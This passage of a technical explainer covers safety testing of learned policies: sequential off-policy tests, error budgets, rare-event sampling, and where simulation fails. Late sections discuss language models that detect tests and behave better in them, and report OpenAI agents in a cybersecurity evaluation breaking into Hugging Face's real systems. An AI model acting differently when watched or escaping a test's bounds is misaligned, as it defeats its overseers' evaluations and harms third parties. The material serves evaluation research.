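The bet $\lambda_n$ depends only on earlier trips. Wealth grows when a trip does less harm than $m$ and shrinks when it does more. The upper bound $U_n$ is $w$ times the largest $m$ whose wealth is still below $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the test's allowed error. To decide, the operator only needs to track the wealth for $m = \ell/w$, and can promote the candidate once that wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

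Jean Ville's 1939 inequality implies that the wealth for the true average has at most an $\alpha$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Statisticians call this bound anytime-valid because it covers every sample size at once, so the operator can safely check it after each batch.

### How many trips a decision takes

Suppose the developers propose candidate C, which goes fast on 15% of steps and has a true cost of 0.03 near misses per trip, so it should pass. A fast step has a weight of 0.75 and a slow step 1.0625, so a ten-step trip has a weight of at most about 1.83, and a cap of 2 never applies. The cap sets the upper bound on the score at 20, which is ten near misses with a weight of 2 each. With Tangri and Calliess's settings, the first test has an allowed error of 0.01875, so the wealth has to reach about 53.

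Dejavu's wealth grows slowly because each bet must be small enough that a trip scoring 20 would lose no more than half of it. Even with the largest bet this permits, a trip without a near miss raises the wealth by only about 0.13%, and a typical near miss lowers it by about 1.8%. A hundred baseline trips contain about four near misses, so the wealth grows by about 5% per hundred trips.

The paper gives a general lower bound on the average number of trips before promotion:

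$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\; \frac{w-\ell}{s}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the slack, or how far the average score is below the limit, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The constant $\kappa$ is almost exactly 1 in this example. For C, the slack is 0.02, so the first term in the brackets is about 61 and the second is 19.95/0.02 = 997.5. The result is 2 × 3.98 × 997.5, or about 7,900 trips. The paper's upper bound is about 15,900 trips, but it assumes a bet chosen using C's true slack and variance, which the operator doesn't know.

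Waiting also causes harm, because over 7,900 trips the baseline causes about 79 more near misses than C would have. The developers would probably prefer a faster candidate, but that would take even longer. One that goes fast on 22% of steps has a true cost of 0.044 and would need at least 26,000 trips.

Most of this wait is due to the theoretical maximum score, and very little to the scores that actually occur. If the operator counted only whether a trip had any near miss, and allowed near misses on 5% of trips, the highest score would be 2 instead of 20, and the minimum for C would fall to about 760 trips. For the same reason, Dejavu does not use a doubly robust estimator. Such an estimator can lower the variance by using the simulator's predictions, but it widens the range of possible scores, which would at least double the second term in the formula.

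Even a narrow range of scores doesn't help much when accidents are very rare. Held and colleagues suggested a limit of 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles. Assuming ten-mile trips, at most one accident per trip and a weight cap of 2, a candidate that never crashed would still need about 16 billion miles of baseline driving to pass.

### One error budget for all tests

The chance of approving a bad policy grows with the number of tests, even if each test has an allowed error of only 5%. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds of their algorithm was at most $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed error per test. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At 5% per test, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Collecting new data for each test, as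 Radi and colleagues did, avoids the problem of reusing data, but the risk still grows with each test. Ten independent tests of unsafe candidates, each with a 5% error rate, would approve at least one of them 40% of the time.

When several candidates are ready at once, sharing a fixed error budget between their tests limits the overall chance of wrongly approving one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the allowed error equally between the candidates. For ten candidates and a total of 5%, each test gets 0.5%, which widens a normal confidence margin from 1.64 to 2.58 standard errors. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) also tests several candidates together, because methods that test only one fall back on the baseline too often.

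Dejavu has to divide its budget among an unlimited number of future tests. Tangri and Calliess set a lifetime budget of 0.075. They give half of it to the first baseline's tests, a sixth to the second's, a twelfth to the third's, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many baselines there are. They split each baseline's share between its first test and a reserve for later ones.

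| Test | Allowed error |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 1.88% |
| Second candidate, if the first fails | 0.94% |
| Third candidate, if the first two fail | 0.31% |
| Next candidate, if the first passes | 2.71% |

The last row is higher because when a test promotes its candidate, its allowance carries over to the next test. If the promoted policy is safe, the test made no error, so the allowance is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make that failure more likely. When a test refuses its candidate, its allowance is gone, but the next candidate's test still starts with all the trips.

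The number of trips required grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so small allowances are practical. Testing C second instead of first would raise the minimum from about 7,900 trips to 9,300, including the trips already collected.

With another 0.025 allowed for the chance that the original baseline was unsafe, there is a guaranteed probability of at least 90% that every policy ever deployed has an expected cost within the limit.

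### What a bad simulator costs

The scores used in the bound depend on real trips and on the two policies' action probabilities, which the developers can compute. The bound does not use the simulator, so if every assumption holds, even a completely inaccurate simulator can't raise an unsafe candidate's chance of passing above the error budget.

A bad simulator does lead to bad candidates, though. The delivery robot's simulator gives a fast step a near-miss probability of 0.005, so going fast on all ten steps has a simulated cost of 0.05, which just meets the limit. A policy trained against that limit could go fast all the time, with a true cost of 0.20. To get C, the developers would have to set the simulated limit at 0.0075, but they couldn't learn this from the simulator. Each failed attempt uses up real trips and part of the error budget. An operator with a poor enough simulator might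 never promote anything, which is safe only in the sense that the baseline keeps running.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with a second simulator standing in for the real environment. In the first, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 3.21 metres a second. In the second, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The third is a small grid with icy squares to avoid. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. For instance, a move on the icy grid succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30 to 40% in the "real" version.

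In a comparison of four methods over 20 runs each, Dejavu kept its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. HCPI was safe but barely improved on the baseline. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between randomised simulators and deploys without a test, also stayed safe. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies over the cost limit.

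These results favour Dejavu, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of its test. Dejavu's candidates trained for about four million simulated steps each, whereas HCPI's came from a single CPO step on 64 "real" runs. HCPI might have promoted more candidates if they had been better. SPiDR used no "real" data in the main comparison, but the researchers chose its penalty by trying several values in the "real" environment, which an operator couldn't do without risk.

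Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10% or less. A method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Costs were also common in these tasks, with limits between 1.4 and 8 per run, so the tests provide little evidence about rare accidents.

### When the guarantee fails

Dejavu's guarantee assumes that the cap on the weights never applies. When it does apply, it makes a candidate look safer than it is. With a cap of 2, candidate A's average score is 0.047 instead of 0.10. That is just under the limit, so we would expect the test to promote A given at least 54,000 trips. The error budget doesn't protect against this, because the bound is for the capped average, which is too low.

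The operator can check for this by averaging the cumulative weights at each step. Without a cap, the average is 1 at every step, so a lower average shows how much the cap has removed. For A, the average falls to 0.41 by the tenth step. The same check can reveal missing coverage, as in the loading bay.

The cap applied in the experiments. The table shows the average weight remaining on each task and the most harm the score could miss if the loss was the same at every step.

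| Task | Cost limit | Average weight kept | Harm the score could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Hazard zones | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Icy grid | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The errors were probably much smaller, since this worst case requires the maximum cost to fall exactly where the cap applies. But the guarantee did not strictly hold on any of the three tasks, so the good safety record is experimental evidence. An operator who needs the guarantee should refuse any candidate for which the cap removes a meaningful amount of weight.

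Capping each step's weight separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, no candidate's estimated cost could exceed the baseline's 0.04, so even A would look safe.

A second assumption is that the developers choose each candidate without looking at the current baseline's trips or test results. After a refusal, developers will naturally want to find out what went wrong and adjust the next candidate, but this breaks the assumption because Dejavu tests that candidate on the same trips. Fitting the simulator to those trips breaks it too. To avoid this, developers can use logs from earlier baselines, set some current trips aside for training, as HCPI does, or decide on a series of increasingly cautious candidates before the first test.

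Dejavu also needs the trips to be independent and the world to stay the same. Twenty robots in the same crowded building on the same afternoon face many of the same conditions, so their trips carry less information than 20 independent ones. A test that needs more trips also needs the world to stay the same for longer. A single robot that makes 50 trips a day would take more than five months to make 7,900, and by then the building might be busier. Tangri and Calliess list both independence and fixed dynamics as limitations. Thomas and colleagues give a similar warning about HCPI, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because users' behaviour changes.

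### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, the candidate receives the live robot's observations and records what it would do, while the baseline stays in control. This is replay on current data, with the real sensors and delays, and the candidate's choices put no one at risk. But if the log contains no fast crossings of the loading bay, more baseline trips won't add any. Shadow running would show that candidate A would choose to cross the bay fast half the time, but not what would happen if it did.

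To learn that, the operator has to let the candidate act, and can do so a little at a time. HCPI's cross-validated version searches among mixed policies of the form

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the candidate's share of the decisions. HCPI uses the mixture to avoid choosing a candidate that only looks good on its training data, but the same formula describes a gradual release.

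Suppose A makes 1% of the decisions in the building with the loading bay, so that the robot crosses the bay fast on 0.5% of trips. Even if every fast crossing caused a near miss, these crossings would add only 0.005 near misses per trip. The other nine steps contribute about 0.037, which the operator can estimate from the logs, so the total stays below 0.05 whatever the risk in the bay. Over 10,000 trips, the robot would make about 50 fast crossings and have about ten near misses there. The simulator predicts only two or three, because it gives a fast crossing a 5% risk, so the operator would learn that the simulator badly underestimates the risk.

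A full release of A would produce the same 50 crossings in 100 trips, with the same ten near misses in the bay. Gradual release therefore involves as many near misses for the same information, but it keeps the average harm within the limit and gives the operator time to stop. The worst-case calculation also depends on knowing the maximum harm per crossing. If a fast crossing could kill someone, even a 1% share might be too much.

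The operator could instead give A complete control of some trips. In the original example, without the dangerous bay, running A on 10% of trips would raise the average from 0.04 to 0.046 near misses per trip. Because those trips are on-policy for A, the operator can evaluate them without importance weights and see how A's decisions affect later situations. But people who meet the robot on one of A's trips face twice the permitted risk, even though the fleet's average stays within the limit.

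Several small updates can also produce a better policy than a single update. With 200 Mountain Car runs in total, Thomas and colleagues got an average score of about 0.6 from a single update and between 0.7 and 0.86 from repeated updates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs from each new policy were closer to those the next candidate would produce, so the later bounds were tighter.

An operator can also design a policy to collect data. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a policy for estimating a candidate's reward with no more noise and no more expected harm than running the candidate itself. That helps if the candidate is acceptable to run, but a policy that is no more harmful than candidate A could still cause twice the permitted number of near misses. Chen and colleagues say that a fixed limit on harm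 could replace the comparison with the candidate, but that there may then be no policy that satisfies it.

The method of Wendl and colleagues protects individual runs by switching to a conservative policy when a pessimistic forecast of the run's cost reaches the limit. Until then, the new policy can visit situations that the conservative one would avoid and collect some of the missing data. The new policy's simulated training runs end wherever the conservative policy would take over, which encourages it to find useful behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch. The forecast must be right about whether the conservative policy can still recover, and it comes from a model in situations that no log contains.

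## Where safety assurance from simulation fails

A candidate policy can pass a correctly run safety test and still do serious harm after deployment. The harm may be too rare to appear in the test, or it may have a cause that the test leaves out. People may also change their behaviour in response to the new policy. More simulated runs help with rare harm, up to a point, but do little about the other two problems.

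### Harm too rare to see

Suppose a policy fails on a share $p$ of its runs. The chance that it completes $n$ independent runs without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a delivery robot makes a thousand independent trips without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that it crashes on fewer than about 0.3% of trips. This bound is about 3 divided by the number of trips, where the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996).

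*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this calculation to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their cars did no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and the cars would be involved in about 96 deaths. By 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, too few to rule out a death rate 200 times the human one.

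Fleets have grown since. At the same pace, the almost 4,000 cars that Waymo recalled in June 2026 could cover 275 million miles in about four months. But they would drive those miles on public roads after the policy's release, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new policy.

Language models have the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it, and finding no failures would show only that the rate is below about 30 in 10 million. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If users had 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

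The rule also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If an automated grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. When the runs are simulated, the rule bounds the failure rate in the simulator, which may be lower than the rate in deployment however large $n$ is.

### Making rare failures common

The best reply to this problem is rare-event sampling. The tester simulates dangerous situations far more often than they would really occur, then gives each one less weight. If $p_0(x)$ is the assumed real probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

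$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the policy fails in } x_i].$$

This is importance sampling again, but the weights now correct for the choice of situations instead of the choice of actions.

Suppose floors are wet on one trip in 1,000, and the delivery robot crashes on 10% of those trips but never on dry floors. Its crash rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain no crash. If the tester makes the floor wet on half of the 1,000 trips, there will be about 50 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

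Testers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an algorithm to find them. They simulated a self-driving car among five other cars on about two kilometres of a Californian highway, and varied how the cars started and how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the car came within a fraction of a second of a collision. Their algorithm, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

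1. Draw scenarios from a distribution that represents normal traffic, and simulate them.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%.
3. Shift the distribution towards those scenarios, giving more weight to the ones that are more likely in normal traffic.
4. Repeat with the new distribution. At the end, draw fresh scenarios from it and reweight the results.

The search algorithm learned to box the car in and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. For a driving policy that uses camera images, the resulting traffic produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic. At the rarest level of danger, 50,000 runs gave an estimated rate of 5.9 per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 177,000 runs for the same precision, which is about 2.5 times the 70,000 used here, including 20,000 for the search.

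The search can also use more runs than it saves. For a policy without camera images, it took 500,000 runs, and ordinary sampling with the same total number of runs would have been more accurate at every danger level compared. The method should be most useful for failures much rarer than these.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, describes a related method called subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose one run in ten comes fairly close to a collision, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for six steps. The failure rate is then one in a million, and the tester can estimate it without waiting for an event that rare. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use such techniques and that scenarios with many variables are a key difficulty.

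### If the assumed situations are wrong

All these estimates depend on $p_0$. If floors in the real building are wet on one trip in 100, the robot's true crash rate is one in 1,000, ten times the estimate. If a crash needs three independent conditions and each is twice as common as the tester assumed, the errors multiply and the estimate is too low by a factor of eight.

O'Kelly and colleagues say that the estimated crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate the distribution of normal traffic. They learned the other drivers' behaviour from recordings of real highway traffic, but assumed the distributions of starting positions and speeds. Every car starts at 10 to 20 metres a second, so the estimate leaves out crashes that begin with a car arriving at 30. Badithela and colleagues, who include O'Kelly, later made the same objection to rare-event sampling for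 self-driving cars, and regard real-world evaluation as the gold standard.

A wrong distribution matters less if the aim is only to find failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the test software added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, while a much simpler driving model crashed in 40% of runs.

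The researchers then trained two search methods on 1,000 runs each and tested each on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors, caused a crash in 94.6% of runs, but the crashes were much alike. A method based on a diffusion model caused only nine crashes, but they were more varied and came from more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

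With these results, engineers can fix faults that 2,000 ordinary runs missed. But neither 94.6% nor 3% is the truck's failure rate, because the search methods were designed to find errors that cause crashes. An operator deciding whether to release the truck would still need to know how likely such errors are.

### Rare failures of language models

A language model can reach the same failure through a huge number of texts, so a good sampling distribution is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered copy of the model to fail more often. The training raises the probability of something that tends to accompany the failure, such as writing a delete command, and penalises the copy for departing too far from the original's word choices. If a few texts start to dominate the importance weights, the algorithm increases the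 penalty. The researchers then sample fresh texts from the copy and weight each failure by the original model's probability of writing that text, divided by the copy's.

They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In most cases, the event was the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in a short text. These events are harmless, but researchers can calculate their true probabilities accurately. At each point in an ordinary text, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, so even a text without a particular token helps measure how likely that token is.

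For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for the training of the copy. With 128 texts per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event.

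The method still has to find the ways the model can fail. If the copy learns one route to a failure and misses a more likely one, the estimate will usually be far too low, even though the weights of the sampled texts may look stable. Yang and colleagues say the observed weights can't prove that the sample covers routes nobody has seen. The method also estimates the failure rate for one fixed prompt, whereas a developer needs an average over everything users might ask. The largest model in the tests had about 2.6 billion parameters, and none of the events was a long series of harmful actions by an agent.

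Williams and colleagues suggest choosing prompts by stratified sampling, which means replaying more of the kinds of conversation where failures are likely and then correcting for their share of real use. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and 90% of these failures occur in 1% of conversations. A million replays from that 1% would contain about nine failures, instead of the 0.1 expected from a million ordinary replays. But the developer has to know which 1% to choose. Williams and colleagues also warn that this won't be enough if a new ability creates a danger that old conversations do not bring out.

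### Causes that neither source contains

A search can only find failures that the simulator can represent. In the truck tests, the only disturbance was an error in the position of the nearest vehicle. The search could not have found a crash caused by a misread road sign, however many runs it used.

Even the position errors may be unrealistic. Warner and colleagues assumed errors as large as a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets the requirement should be at least as safe. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring every sensor, but the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Their model scores the error at each moment separately, which makes a long series of errors in the same direction very unlikely in the simulation. A badly aligned sensor could produce such a series on every trip, and the researchers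 found that a crash in this scene required errors with a leftward bias.

Engineers can sometimes use logs to find what a simulator lacks, but not if the baseline has avoided the situations that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a corridor has a glass door that the delivery robot's laser sensor cannot detect. The baseline always goes slowly there, so its bumper stops it gently against the glass, and nobody counts this as a near miss. Engineers build the simulator from the robot's laser maps, so the simulated corridor has no door. Candidate A goes fast there and would break the glass.

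The simulator predicts no harm at the door and the logs contain none, so estimators that combine the two would make no correction. The simulator and the logs agree because both depend on the same sensor and the same cautious driving, but an operator might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

One partial remedy is to add hazards to the simulator deliberately. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* does this, using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to select scenes where the danger depends on both the image and the instruction, and where the right action is ambiguous. For example, the instruction might not specify which bottle to pick up, or a safe grip might require holding a knife by its handle. The paper leaves out plainly unsafe requests because a simple filter could reject them without running the policy.

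The approach covers a wider range of hazards, but a person or a model still has to think of each scene. The video simulator also has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

When a cause is missing from both the simulator and the logs, the operator needs new evidence from the real world. Someone could inspect the building before A's first trip, or let A run there with an attendant beside it. Neither guarantees that anyone will encounter the dangerous situation, but both can reveal things that another million simulated trips would not.

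### When people and attackers adapt

People learn how an agent behaves and change their own behaviour in response. Candidate C goes fast on 15% of steps and has a true rate of 0.03 near misses per trip, within the limit of 0.05. Suppose people notice after a few weeks that the robot always tries to stop for them, and they no longer step aside. If this doubles the risk of a near miss on a fast step to 4%, C's rate rises to 0.06, which is over the limit even though the original estimate was correct for the building before C arrived.

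In the highway simulator of O'Kelly and colleagues, cars react to each other within a run, but the simulated drivers do not learn from one run to the next. The researchers also point out that their traffic data do not show how people interact with self-driving cars. If real drivers find that such a car always brakes for them, they may cut in front of it more often than they would with a human driver. The car being tested would then have changed normal traffic, and with it the failure rate.

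A gradual release may not reveal this. If C makes 1% of the trips in every building, people's habits will still depend mostly on the baseline. Giving C every trip in one building would let people there adapt to it, and the operator could see the effect before going further, but the people in that building would bear all the risk.

People's conversations with a language model also change. Williams and colleagues mention world events, seasons and new third-party tools as causes, along with users learning what the model can do. Changes in privacy rules can also alter which conversations a developer may replay. A developer can respond by treating an estimate as temporary, repeating it with recent data, and continuing to measure harm after release.

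Attackers are a harder case because they look for situations where a policy fails. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a user who tries it once will almost never get one. An attacker who submits it a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and may need only one attempt after finding a better prompt.

A failure rate measured in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a policy will behave under deliberate misuse. Developers instead use red teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that cause harm. A useful measure is how much time and money an attacker would need to make the policy fail.

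### When a policy can tell a test from real use

Testing in a simulator relies on the policy acting the same way there as it will after release, even if the simulated world is inaccurate. This fails if the policy can detect a test and acts differently in it. Its action probabilities are then $\pi(a \mid s, \text{test})$ in the simulator and $\pi(a \mid s, \text{real})$ after release, and test runs measure only the first, however many are run.

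A policy can behave differently in simulation and deployment without any intent to deceive. A neural network trained on both computer-generated and real images may respond to differences between them. Language models are a further concern because they can reason explicitly about who is watching and what the grader wants.

There is some evidence that reasoning about being tested affects a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 reasoned about being tested or graded, this appeared to influence its decisions more often in traditional alignment tests than in replayed conversations. However, they judged the influence from the model's written reasoning, which doesn't show how much its failure rate changed. Researchers could measure that directly by changing only the signs that the task is a test and comparing the failure rates.

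Another approach is to leave out the tests that the model recognised as tests, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. This misses any test that the model recognised without saying so in writing.

Testing can miss serious harm even when a model rarely recognises that it is being tested, if it does so in the tests that matter most. Suppose a model has an opportunity to do something dangerous in one conversation in 1,000, and does it in 10% of those conversations. Its real failure rate is one in 10,000. If it recognises exactly the tests that offer such an opportunity, which are only 0.1% of all the tests, and behaves well in them, the measured failure rate is zero.

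A cautious developer could count a test as failed whenever the model recognises it as a test, but the resulting upper bound on the failure rate would be too loose for rare harms. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged about 5% of replayed conversations to be tests, so this method could never give an estimated failure rate below about 5%. A more practical approach is to make tests as much like real use as possible, then compare the forecast with what happens after release. The comparison can reveal that the model behaves worse in real use than in the tests, but only after some users have been harmed.

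### When a test reaches the real world

Simulated failures are harmless only if they stay inside the simulator. A simulated robot arm cannot knock over a real cup, but a language model that runs commands uses a real computer even during a test. The model may also have a network connection, or find a way to get one.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR described the incident in an August report.

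Simulating the results of an agent's commands keeps the agent itself off live systems. Williams and colleagues did this in their coding tests, but their simulator still had read-only access to real network services.

Removing that access would make the test safer but less realistic, because each of the aids they tried made the simulated results more convincing. The agent might then recognise the test more easily. Read-only access isn't complete protection either, since a request for data can itself carry a secret to whoever receives it. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping real passwords and customer data out of the test, blocking connections it doesn't need, and watching the agent as closely as they would after release.

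### What an average can hide

A limit on expected cost allows low risk in one place to offset high risk in another. Suppose the delivery robot makes 95% of its trips through offices, with 0.03 near misses per trip, and 5% through a hospital ward, with 0.40. The average is 0.0485, so the robot meets the limit of 0.05, even though patients on the ward face a rate eight times the limit.

The operator can set a separate limit for each group of people, but this needs more data. Only one trip in 20 passes through the ward, so collecting a given number of trips there takes 20 times as many in total. The operator also has to know which groups to separate. If the robot is dangerous mainly to people who use wheelchairs, and the log doesn't record who uses one, comparing wards won't reveal the danger. Badithela and colleagues' confidence intervals also apply only to a policy's mean performance over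 a range of environments, so a narrow interval does not rule out an environment where the policy usually fails.

Averages can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a policy has 0.03 near misses per trip and causes a serious injury on one trip in 10,000. If the operator counts an injury as 100 near misses, injuries add only 0.01 to the average, and the policy passes with 0.04, even though it would injure about 100 people over a million trips.

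One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst 1% of trips. Without the injuries, that average would be about 1, since nearly all of those trips would have a single near miss. The injuries raise it to about 2, which is much easier to notice than the rise in the overall average from 0.03 to 0.04. A separate limit on injuries is simpler, but the operator would need about 30,000 trips without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

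Giving a disaster a very high score increases the amount of data needed, because the number of trips Dejavu needs depends on the largest possible score for a trip. For candidate C, that score was 20, and it needed at least about 7,900 trips. If one accident could score as much as 1,000 near misses, the largest score would be 2,000, and C would need about 800,000 trips to pass even if the average stayed the same.
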